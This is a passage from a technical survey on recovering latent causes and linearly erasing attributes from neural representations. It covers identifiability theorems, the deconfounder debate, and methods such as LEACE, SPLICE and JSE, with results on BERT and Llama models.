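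Tan and colleagues tested their method, TIVA, on the CelebA task using the hidden features of a pretrained image network and no annotations except the smiling labels. In one version, they trained an encoder to keep information about the image but leave out whatever a second network could use to predict smiling. This version's worst-case accuracy was 60.3%, above EIIL's 50.5% but below the 67.3% that ZIN reached with seven annotations. The other version selected individual hidden features instead of learning combinations of them, and reached only 45.7%, slightly less than ERM. Tan and colleagues suggest that the suitable attributes were not available as single features, so the method had to disentangle them first.

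## When latent causes can be recovered from data

Causal representation learning tries to undo the kind of mixing that hampered TIVA. It assumes that the observations are an unknown mixture of latent causal variables, and tries to recover those variables and the causal relations between them. One could then predict the label from its causes alone.

In the simplest case, the observations are $x = Az$, where both the matrix $A$ and the latents $z$ are unknown. Reordering or rescaling the latents, with matching changes to $A$, leaves the data unchanged, so no method can recover their order or scale. If these are the only ambiguities, the latents are identifiable up to permutation and scaling. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) define this in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* to mean that every mixing matrix that fits the data has the form $\hat A = APD$,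 where $P$ reorders the columns of $A$ and $D$ rescales them. The definition assumes unlimited data and does not guarantee that an algorithm will find such a matrix.

### Why independence is not enough

Let $z_1$ stand for shape and $z_2$ for colour, and let them be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

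Both new variables have variance 1, and their covariance is $(\mathrm{Var}(z_2) - \mathrm{Var}(z_1))/2 = 0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same joint distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$. If $R$ is the rotation matrix, $x = Az$ and $x = (AR^{-1})u$ describe the data equally well. The same holds for any other angle, and more data would not distinguish between these descriptions.

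Someone who mistook $u_2$ for colour and deleted it would keep only $u_1$. This would remove half the variance of shape (the useful signal) and leave half the variance of colour (the spurious one).

If the mixing is linear, only Gaussian latents have this ambiguity. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the data would form the corners of a square. After the rotation, $u_1$ would be zero exactly when $u_2$ is not, so the rotated variables would be dependent and one could rule them out. With nonlinear mixing, continuous non-Gaussian latents are ambiguous too, because one can transform each latent to be Gaussian and then rotate the pair. The rotated variables are independent, and some nonlinear function maps them back to the data.

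### What removes the ambiguity

Data from several environments can help identify the latent causes. Suppose the variance of $z_1$ rises to 4 in a second environment while that of $z_2$ stays at 1. The covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is then $-1.5$, so the rotated pair no longer looks independent. Apart from order and scale, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the only linear combinations that are uncorrelated in both environments. If both variances had risen to 4, every rotation would still fit the data.

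The second environment is an intervention on a single latent, $z_1$. It changes the covariance matrix of $x$ by $3a_1a_1^\top$, where $a_1$ is the column of $A$ for $z_1$, so we can recover $a_1$ from the difference between the environments. If $z_1$ caused $z_2$, the difference would also include the effect on $z_2$.

An auxiliary variable, such as the time of a measurement, can replace the environment label if the latents are independent given its value and their distributions change with it.

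Methods that assume sparsity need no labels of any kind. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are usually zero and rarely nonzero together, most of the nonzero data points lie on two lines through the origin, and those lines point along the columns of $A$. Other methods assume that few causal arrows connect the latents. Lin and colleagues showed with their mirror-image argument that any method without environment labels must make an outside assumption, and both forms of sparsity are such assumptions.

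### A theorem for latent confounding

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, use environments to separate the latent causes of the label, $S$, from other latent factors, $Z$. In the graph of their latent causal invariance model (LaCIM), a hidden confounder $U$ affects both $S$ and $Z$ ($S \leftarrow U \to Z$), both generate the input ($S \to X \leftarrow Z$), and only $S$ generates the label ($S \to Y$). In photographs of cats and dogs, $S$ would be the animal's form, $Z$ the surroundings, and $U$ the time and weather in which the photographer worked. For example, a photographer who goes out on sunny mornings might mostly find dogs on grass.

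The environment may change the distribution of $U$ and its effects on $S$ and $Z$, but nothing else:

$$p^e(x, y) = \int p(x \mid s, z)\; p(y \mid s)\; p^e(s, z)\; ds\, dz.$$

The learner knows which environment each example came from but observes none of $U$, $S$ and $Z$.

The theorem covers $m$ environments and a confounder with $K$ possible values. Given the environment and the value of $U$, all coordinates of $S$ and $Z$ are independent and follow exponential-family distributions, such as Gaussians, with $N_S$ and $N_Z$ parameters in total. The input is $X = f_x(S,Z) + \varepsilon_x$ and the label is $Y = f_y(S) + \varepsilon_y$. Sun and colleagues assume:

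1. The characteristic functions (Fourier transforms) of the two noise distributions are nonzero almost everywhere, as they are for Gaussian noise.
2. $f_x$ has continuous first and second derivatives, and both $f_x$ and $f_y$ are one-to-one.
3. The sufficient statistics of each coordinate (for a Gaussian, its value and its square) are linearly independent and twice differentiable.
4. The values that these statistics take fill some open region.
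5. The environments are diverse. The $m \times K$ table of probabilities $P^e(U)$ has full column rank, and so does the matrix that records how the parameters of $S$ and $Z$ differ across environments and values of $U$.

Then any two such models that agree on $p^e(x,y)$ in every training environment also agree on how the label depends on $S$. Their sufficient statistics for $S$ differ only by a reordering and a constant shift, as do those for $Z$. The recovered causes are therefore not mixed with $Z$.

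The last assumption requires at least

$$m \ge K \qquad \text{and} \qquad mK \ge \max(N_S, N_Z) + 1.$$

If each group has ten Gaussian coordinates whose means and variances can both vary, then $N_S = N_Z = 20$. A two-valued confounder then requires 11 environments, and a five-valued one requires 5. Sun and colleagues say this requirement may be a drawback of their model.

The label distinguishes $S$ from $Z$ because it gives a second view of $S$. As Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, an earlier version of the work, inverting $f_x$ and inverting $f_y$ must give the same $S$. But $f_y$ cannot be one-to-one when $S$ is continuous and the label has only a few classes, so the theorem excludes ordinary classification. For class labels, Sun and colleagues prove only that some identifiable model lies arbitrarily close to the true one, which is much weaker because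 the true model itself may not be identifiable. In a linear mixture, for example, independent non-Gaussian latents are identifiable even when they are arbitrarily close to Gaussian, but Gaussian latents are not.

### Training and testing LaCIM

LaCIM is a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each input as latent variables and learns to reconstruct the input from them. It has an encoder $q^e(s,z \mid x)$, a decoder $p(x \mid s,z)$, a classifier $p(y \mid s)$ and a model $p^e(s,z)$ of how the latents are distributed. For each environment, training minimises

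$$\mathbb{E}_{p^e(x,y)}\left[-\log q^e(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{q^e(s,z \mid x)}\left[\frac{p(y \mid s)}{q^e(y \mid x)} \log \frac{p(x \mid s,z)\,p^e(s,z)}{q^e(s,z \mid x)}\right]\right],$$

where $q^e(y \mid x)$ is the average of $p(y \mid s)$ over the encoder's output. The first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards latents that explain the input. All environments share the decoder and the classifier.

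A new environment has no index to give the encoder, so at test time LaCIM searches for the $s$ and $z$ that make the input most probable under the decoder, then predicts the label from $s$.

On simulated data, Sun and colleagues measured how closely the recovered latents correlated with the true ones. Averaged over $S$ and $Z$, the correlation was 0.56 when they pooled the environments, 0.74 with three environments and 0.78 with five. The three-environment and five-environment settings used the same total amount of data.

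They then compared test accuracy on three kinds of images: cats and dogs on grass or snow, coloured digits, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The brain scan environments differed in age or in tau, a protein marker of the disease.

| Method | Animals, 8 environments | Animals, 14 | Digits, 2 | Scans by age, 2 | Scans by tau, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3% | 59.3% | 91.9% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
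| IRM | 61.4% | 62.8% | 92.9% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| Autoencoder without the split | 60.4% | 64.3% | 93.6% | 62.7% | 66.6% |
| LaCIM | 63.2% | 66.4% | 96.6% | 63.8% | 67.3% |

LaCIM came first in every column, but the split into $S$ and $Z$ accounts for only 0.7 to 3.0 points of its lead. The digits are also easier than those in Arjovsky and colleagues' Colored MNIST, because Sun and colleagues did not flip any labels, and even ERM did well on them.

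The experiments with two environments probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. With $m = 2$, the theorem allows the confounder at most two values and each group at most three parameters, which is enough for only one Gaussian coordinate with a variable mean and variance, but Sun and colleagues' pictures of the learned digits show at least two coordinates of $S$.

A direct test of the separation gave a weak result. The test used 120 images, each made by pasting an animal from one photograph into the scenery of another. LaCIM classified 55% correctly, and the other methods 49% to 50%. With 120 images, 55% is about one standard error above chance.

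### A pretrained model as the second view

LaCIM needs labelled environments. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, try to use a single dataset by comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning. As in Prashant and Ribeiro's setting, the right prediction is an average over the possible values of a hidden confounder $U$, but here a shift changes only the probability of each value given the text. Suppose a text has a positive label with probability 0.9 if $U = 1$ and 0.3 if $U = 0$. The best prediction is 0.84 if 90% of such texts have $U = 1$ in training, but 0.36 if only 10% do at test. Since the test figure isn't known in advance, Yu and colleagues propose weighting the values of $U$ by their overall frequencies instead of their probabilities given the text. If the two values are equally common overall, the prediction is 0.6. This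 is $p(y \mid do(x))$, the distribution of the label if someone set the text to $x$ regardless of $U$. It is a cautious default, and the best prediction for a particular test set may differ.

The data alone do not determine $p(y \mid do(x))$, so causal fine-tuning (CFT) assumes a more detailed graph with three measurements of each text. $R_0$ is its representation in the frozen pretrained model, $R_1$ is its representation in the fine-tuned model, and $\Phi$ is a summary of low-level features. The assumptions are:

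- A stable latent cause $C$ affects both representations and the label. It is the only source of dependence between $R_0$ and $R_1$.
- Each representation also has its own spurious latent, $S_0 \to R_0$ and $S_1 \to R_1$. A change of environment acts only on $S_1$.
- Hidden confounders link $\Phi$ with $R_1$ and $\Phi$ with the label.
- $\Phi$ affects the label only through $C$.
- The representations satisfy invertibility conditions under which an earlier theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues recovers what two views of the same input share, here $C$.

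Under these assumptions,

$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{\Phi'}\left[p(y \mid C(x), \Phi')\right].$$

$C$ comes from the given text and $\Phi'$ from randomly chosen other texts. In practice, CFT shuffles $\Phi$ among the texts in a batch 20 times and averages the predictions.

To learn $C$, it adds to the ordinary classification loss the term

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert p(c \mid r_0) - p(c \mid r_1) \rVert^2\right] - H(p(c \mid r_0)) - H(p(c \mid r_1)).$$

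The squared distance makes the two models agree on $C$, and the entropies $H$ keep $C$ from collapsing to a constant. A small network computes $\Phi$ from averaged token embeddings.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment, they attached meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and", and in another they added strings that named Amazon or Yelp as the source. The cue matched the label 90% of the time in training. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for test sets where the cue matched 90% and then 10% of the time:

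| Method | Suffixes, Yelp | Suffixes, Amazon | Source strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.9 → 49.2 | 92.4 → 49.3 | 91.4 → 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 92.8 → 62.9 | 92.2 → 59.8 | 91.3 → 47.4 |
| CFT | 93.0 → 58.4 | 92.4 → 56.4 | 90.6 → 49.2 |
| $C$ only | 93.0 → 57.8 | 92.2 → 53.4 | 91.1 → 42.3 |
| $C$ and $\Phi$ without shuffling | 92.4 → 51.1 | 91.8 → 48.0 | 90.0 → 15.1 |
| $\Phi$ only | 89.3 → 19.1 | 89.8 → 12.4 | 89.8 → 12.6 |

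When the cue reversed, CFT scored 7 to 11 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Its score still fell by at least 34 points, so it relied heavily on the cue. Averaging the weights from several training checkpoints, a general technique with no causal model, scored higher than CFT on both suffix tests. When Yu and colleagues made the injected suffixes four and eight times as strong, CFT scored higher, but by 1.3 points at most.

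The second view matters. Replacing the frozen representation with a copy of the fine-tuned one lowered the score on reversed source strings from 49.2 to 37.2, about the level of ordinary fine-tuning. The method also loses its advantage if the pretrained model already encodes the spurious relation in the same way, because the two views then share it.

The last row of the table conflicts with the assumed graph. In that graph, a change of environment acts only on $S_1$, so the relation between $\Phi$ and the label should be the same in every environment, but in the experiments it reversed. Yu and colleagues say that they violated the graph on purpose, and that they use it to design the objective without claiming to recover the true $C$. The gains are therefore evidence that the training method is useful, but they don't show that the theorem's guarantee holds for text.

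### Estimating the confounder from many causes

Another proposal looks for the confounder in the correlations among the observed variables. Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, ask how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder, since action films hire certain actors and also earn more. Because genre affects many actors at once, it leaves a pattern in who appears with whom. Their method, the deconfounder, has three steps:

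1. Fit a factor model, in which each film has a latent $Z$ that makes the presence of the different actors independent.
2. Estimate $Z$ for each film from its cast.
3. Predict revenue from the cast and the estimated $Z$, which serves as a substitute for the unmeasured confounder.

Wang and Blei argue that if an unmeasured variable still affected several actors and revenue, the actors would be dependent given $Z$, which would contradict the first step. They check the factor model by hiding part of each cast and testing how well the model predicts the hidden part. They also assume that no unmeasured confounder affects only one cause, that one film's cast does not influence another film's revenue, and that every combination of causes is possible at every value of $Z$ (overlap).

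D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows that a good factor model is not enough. Take a confounder $U$ with variance 1 and three causes $A_j = U + \varepsilon_j$, where each noise term has variance 1. Let the outcome be $Y = \beta(A_1 + A_2 + A_3) + \gamma U + \varepsilon_Y$. If everything is Gaussian, these three explanations produce exactly the same data:

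| Effect of each cause ($\beta$) | Effect of the confounder ($\gamma$) | Variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

In each row, the covariance of $Y$ with every cause is 4 and the variance of $Y$ is 17. The deconfounder's estimate of $U$ would be $(A_1 + A_2 + A_3)/4$. Because this estimate is a linear combination of the causes, a linear regression of $Y$ on the causes and the estimate has infinitely many solutions. D'Amour proves that such ambiguity can persist however many causes there are. In his example, the data are consistent with effects of the wrong sign and with effects almost twice the true size.

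Knowing exactly how $U$ relates to the causes is not enough to identify their effect either. Suppose $U = 1$ in 80% of all films but in only half of those with a certain cast, and half of the films with that cast succeed. Among films with this cast, the successes might be exactly those with $U = 1$ or exactly those with $U = 0$. If every film had this cast, 80% would succeed in the first case and 20% in the second. D'Amour proves that without restrictions on how the outcome depends on $U$ and the causes, the causes' effect is identifiable only when there is no confounding.

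If there are so many causes that the cast reveals $U$ completely, each cast occurs with only one value of $U$, and overlap fails. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, make the same objection to any substitute that is a function of the observed causes. They add that restricting the outcome model can fix this but may severely limit where the method applies.

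In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019), Wang and Blei answered an early comment by Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, and maintained that the foundations of their work were intact. They agreed that the method reduces bias but increases variance, and advised against using it when the causes affect one another, as in a time series.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) then challenged the central argument in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be independent coin flips, and let $W$ be 1 exactly when they differ. $W$ stands for a potential outcome, the result a unit would have under some fixed treatment. The causes are independent of each other, and each alone is independent of $W$, leaving nothing for a factor model to correct. Yet the two causes together determine $W$, which is as strong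 as confounding can be. Independence among the causes therefore does not imply that they are jointly independent of another variable.

Wang and Blei responded with new assumptions, under which the causes determine $U$ exactly in the limit of infinitely many causes. Ogburn and colleagues accept that the factor model controls for confounding under these assumptions, but object that the original theorems then refer to undefined quantities, such as the average outcome when $A = 1$ and $A^2 = 10$.

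Despite their objections, Ogburn and colleagues agree that factor models can work when confounding comes from a common structure, such as kinship in genetic studies, and the outcome model is restricted enough. *Multiple Causes* (2019) develops a version that uses some causes as proxies for the shared confounder and estimates the effects of the others. D'Amour also recommends proxies, along with sensitivity analysis, which reports the whole range of effects that fit the data.

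### Language-model activations

Applying identifiability theory to a language model requires a reason to think that its activations are a mixture of latent concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive one from next-token prediction. They assume that discrete concepts $z_1, \dots, z_\ell$, such as tense or topic, generate both a text $x$ and its next token $y$. The model's representation $f(x)$, from which it computes the next-token probabilities, is then approximately

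$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)] + b.$$

Each block lists the log-probabilities of one concept's possible values. The result requires that the tokens' output vectors vary in every direction of the representation space, that the text almost determine the concepts, and that the concepts' probabilities differ little from one next token to another. A confounder that is only weakly reflected in the text violates the second condition.

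The theorem establishes that the representation is a linear mixture, but not that the mixture can be undone. Liu and colleagues call undoing it an ill-posed problem because many decompositions fit equally well. They therefore assume sparsity, meaning that few concepts are active in any one text. Since a log-probability of 0 means certainty rather than absence, they apply the sparsity penalty after a function that approximates the exponential.

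The best version of the extracted components had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised estimates for 27 concepts, in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The average was 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders, a common method for splitting activations into features. Classifiers trained on a few examples from each of 113 datasets often did better with the new components, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets with shifted distributions, the new components did better in nearly all settings.

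Song and colleagues get their extra information from the order of the tokens. They model the activations at token $t$ as $x_t = Az_t$, with

$$z_t = \sum_{\tau > 0} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

$B_\tau$ contains the effects of concepts at earlier tokens, and $M$ contains the effects between concepts at the same token. Earlier tokens play the part of an auxiliary variable. For effects that reach back one token, the latents are identifiable up to permutation and scaling under three assumptions:

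- The probability density is smooth and positive.
- Earlier latents change the distribution of later ones in sufficiently many different ways. With $n$ latents, the condition involves at least $4n$ values of each earlier latent.
- The network of dependencies is sparse. No latent may have a neighbour that is also linked to all of its other neighbours.

The learner must also choose the network with the fewest links among those that fit. The second assumption rules out Gaussian noise, and therefore the rotation example. For the same reason, Song and colleagues train with a penalty based on the Laplace distribution, which changes when rotated.

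On synthetic data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered latents had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. A nonlinear competitor ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. Song and colleagues then trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model. The trained model linked a feature for "appeals" to a later one for "affirmed" in legal texts, and nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. These links are plausible, but there are no true latents to compare them with. Most of the examples also come from a version with 3,072 features for 768 activations. The theorem does not cover that version, because a linear mixture of that shape has no inverse.

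## Erasing a labelled attribute from a representation

If every training example has a label for the attribute, one can erase the attribute from a representation without recovering the other latent causes. Let $x$ be a model's representation of an example, $Z$ the attribute and $Y$ the task label. An eraser is a function $r$ that replaces $x$ with $r(x)$. Fitting $r$ requires attribute labels, but applying it to new examples does not.

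### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal of erasure as linear guarding. A representation linearly guards $Z$ if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor $w \cdot x + b$ of $Z$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the separate predictions' losses. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex.

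They prove that a representation linearly guards a categorical attribute exactly when its mean is the same in every attribute group. For an attribute with the values 0 and 1 and $p = P(Z{=}1)$, equal means are the same thing as zero covariance, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, Z) = p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[x \mid Z{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid Z{=}0]\right).$$

Suppose first that the group means are equal. By convexity, a predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss of its prediction at the group's mean. That prediction is the same for every group, so a constant equal to it does at least as well as the predictor.

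Now suppose a constant is optimal for cross-entropy. The best constant predicts probability $p$ for every example, so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights is $\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)x] = -\mathrm{Cov}(x, Z)$. If the covariance were not zero, moving the weights a small step in its direction would lower the loss.

A linear eraser $r(x) = Px$ changes the covariance $c = \mathrm{Cov}(x, Z)$ to $Pc$, so it achieves guardedness exactly when $Pc = 0$. For a two-valued attribute, deleting one direction, the difference between the group means, is enough. An attribute with $k$ values requires deleting at most $k - 1$ directions.

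### Iterative and adversarial erasure

Earlier methods trained classifiers to find the directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe for the attribute, projects out the direction of the probe's weights, and repeats until a new probe can no longer predict the attribute. Its weakness is that a probe's weights usually do not point along $c$.

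Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The attribute covaries only with $x_2$, so the covariance $c$ points along $(0, 1)$. The best linear predictor of the attribute is proportional to $x_2 - 0.5x_1$, because subtracting $0.5x_1$ removes variation in $x_2$ that is uncorrelated with the attribute. INLP with a least-squares probe therefore projects out $(-0.5, 1)$. This changes the covariance from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.4, 0.2)$, in units of its original length, so a second probe can still predict the attribute. Projecting out the second probe's direction removes the rest of the representation, including all the information in $x_1$, which never covaried with the attribute.

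Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations. After 20 rounds, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. INLP had deleted 360 dimensions by then, while their own method deleted 17.

Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), from 2022, treats erasure as a game in which one player chooses an orthogonal projection and the other trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the projected representation. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations, RLACE reduced prediction accuracy close to chance and changed the representations only slightly, but it took about 100 times as long as their own method. Older adversarial methods trained the whole network against a nonlinear classifier, and a newly trained classifier could often recover the attribute afterwards.

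### The smallest change that achieves guardedness

Many matrices satisfy $Pc = 0$, including the zero matrix. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) uses the one that minimises the mean squared change $\mathbb{E}\|r(x) - x\|^2$.

The solution follows from ordinary regression. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix of $x$. Apart from a constant, the best linear estimate of the attribute is

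$$\hat z = c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu).$$

The error of this estimate is uncorrelated with every coordinate of $x$. A linear function of $x$ is therefore uncorrelated with $Z$ exactly when it is uncorrelated with $\hat z$. For each coordinate $x_i$, the closest function that meets this condition is what remains after regressing $x_i$ on $\hat z$. Since $\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat z) = c$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat z) = c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c$, the eraser is

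$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - \frac{\hat z}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\, c.$$

Belrose and colleagues give a general formula that also covers attributes with more than two values:

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{xz}} W (x - \mu).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, $P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}$ projects orthogonally onto the rescaled directions that covary with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The same eraser is optimal for every squared distance that comes from an inner product.

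In the two-dimensional example, $\hat z$ is proportional to $x_2 - 0.5x_1$, which is uncorrelated with $x_1$. LEACE therefore leaves $x_1$ alone and subtracts $x_2 - 0.5x_1$ from $x_2$:

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1,\ 0.5x_1).$$

The mean squared change is $\mathbb{E}[(x_2 - 0.5x_1)^2] = 1 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. An orthogonal projection would give $(x_1, 0)$, with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE changes the representation less because it replaces the deleted coordinate with its best linear prediction from $x_1$, which carries no linear information about the attribute.

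Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, the biographies labelled with profession and gender. Removing gender from BERT's representations lowered the accuracy of profession prediction from 79.3% to 77.3%. For each profession, they also measured the gap between the shares of men and women correctly recognised. The root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. A gap can remain because guardedness equalises the average scores of men and women overall, not within each profession.

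Erasing an attribute at one layer may not be enough, because later layers are nonlinear and can make it linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that already reflected the earlier erasures. When they removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA 13B this way, the model's loss rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.66, so the increase is good evidence that the model uses this information. But spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the same kind of directions by orthogonal projection, raised the loss to 3.26, so using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

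### Preserving covariance with the task label

LEACE makes the smallest change to the representation as a whole, but that change can still remove most of what the task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to prevent this. Their method, SPLICE (also called SPLINCE), finds the smallest change for which

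$$Pc = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad Pd = d,$$

where $d = \mathrm{Cov}(x, Y)$ is the covariance with the task label. There is no solution if $c$ and $d$ are parallel. For a two-valued attribute and label, SPLICE subtracts a multiple of $c$ from each representation, as LEACE does, but the size of the multiple must be uncorrelated with $Y$.

Suppose that $d = (0.3, 0.3)$ in the two-dimensional example. The last column of this table gives the output of a classifier that computes $x_1 + x_2$ and keeps its weights after the erasure:

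| Eraser | New representation | Mean squared change | Covariance with task label | Output of fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | $(x_1, 0)$ | 1 | (0.3, 0) | $x_1$ |
| LEACE | $(x_1, 0.5x_1)$ | 0.75 | (0.3, 0.15) | $1.5x_1$ |
| SPLICE | $(x_1, x_1)$ | 1 | (0.3, 0.3) | $2x_1$ |

All three erasers keep $x_1$ and nothing else, so a newly trained linear classifier can learn the same function from any of them. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove more generally that two projections with the same kernel, meaning that they delete the same directions, lead to identical predictions when a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation. The theorem requires a loss with a unique minimum.

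If one projection maps two representations to the same point, their difference lies in the shared kernel, so the other projection also maps them to a single point. The two sets of outputs are therefore related by an invertible linear map, which can be folded into the classifier's weights. SPLICE thus cannot preserve any linear task information that LEACE loses, and only changes how the remaining information is arranged.

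The arrangement still matters in two cases. If training penalises large weights, a classifier on $(x_1, x_1)$ has an advantage over one on $(x_1, 0)$ because it can produce the same output with smaller weights. If the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model, their outputs depend directly on the arrangement.

For the first case, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters used Bias in Bios to train classifiers that distinguish professors from other people, and varied how often being a professor coincided with being male. When label and gender matched in 90% of examples, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of $d$ and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLICE keeps all of it by design. After refitting with a weight penalty, SPLICE had the best average and worst-group accuracy when the association was strong. The differences vanished with the weakest penalty, as expected from the theorem. The differences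 were also small on the full dataset of 28 professions. Without refitting, accuracy was 81.3% before erasure, 78.4% with SAL and 81.1% with LEACE or SPLICE. After refitting, the three methods were within 0.2 points of one another.

The language-model experiment tests the second case. Each prompt begins with a profession, as in "The plumber wanted that", and the model predicts "he" or "she". One score measures how strongly stereotype links the profession to men, and another measures factual links, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The researchers erased the stereotype score from the last layer, and SPLICE also preserved covariance with the factual score. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so a value of 1 means no effect:

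| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly removed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept the strongest effect of factual gender. Although SPLICE preserved the task covariance, the factual effect still changed, growing by more than half in both Llama 2 models and shrinking by 29% in Llama 3. When Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters applied SPLICE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factor rose from 15.71 to 78.17. They have no theory of when SPLICE should beat LEACE, and they warn that it can distort representations because it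 prioritises preserving the task covariance over keeping the change small.

### Separating attribute directions from task directions

When attribute and task are correlated, $c$ itself includes task features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, study simulated data in which $x_1$ determines the attribute and $x_2$ determines the task label. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, then $c$ points along $(1, 0.8)$, and LEACE produces

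$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (0,\ x_2 - 0.8x_1).$$

The result, $x_2 - 0.8x_1$, is uncorrelated with the attribute in the training data, but it has only 36% of the variance of $x_2$ and still contains $x_1$, with a negative sign. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are no longer correlated at test time, $x_1$ accounts for 39% of the variance of this coordinate, and a classifier that uses the coordinate relies on the spurious feature in the opposite direction. SPLICE would also keep a multiple of $x_2 - 0.8x_1$.

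This calculation may explain a strange result on Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues found that after erasure with INLP, RLACE or LEACE, classifiers did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones, such as landbirds on water.

Their own method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), tries to delete $x_1$ alone. It fits two logistic regressions together, one for the attribute and one for the task, and requires their weight vectors to be orthogonal. It then proceeds in two nested loops:

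1. The inner loop projects out the task direction and refits both regressions, until it finds no further task direction. The attribute direction should then contain no task features.
2. The outer loop deletes this attribute direction from the original representation and starts the inner loop again.

JSE accepts an attribute direction only if it passes two statistical tests. The direction must predict the attribute better than always guessing the most common value, and better than it predicts the task. INLP uses only the first test, so it can delete a direction that mainly predicts the task.

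JSE assumes that the attribute and the task occupy orthogonal linear subspaces, though their features may be correlated, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ are. It also gives up linear guardedness, because the $x_2$ it keeps still helps to predict the attribute in the training data.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, JSE generalised better than INLP, RLACE and LEACE, especially when the spurious correlation was strong. It only matched LEACE and RLACE on MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions between paired sentences and the spurious cue was a pair of exclamation marks. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in BERT's representations, which would violate the orthogonality assumption.

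In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) try to create the separation that JSE assumes. They measure how much erasing one concept with LEACE degrades a probe for another, train a transformation of the representation to reduce that degradation, and then apply an ordinary eraser. Adding the transformation raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points at a similar level of leakage. Like SPLICE and JSE, the method requires labels for both the task and the attribute.

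### What nonlinear readers can recover

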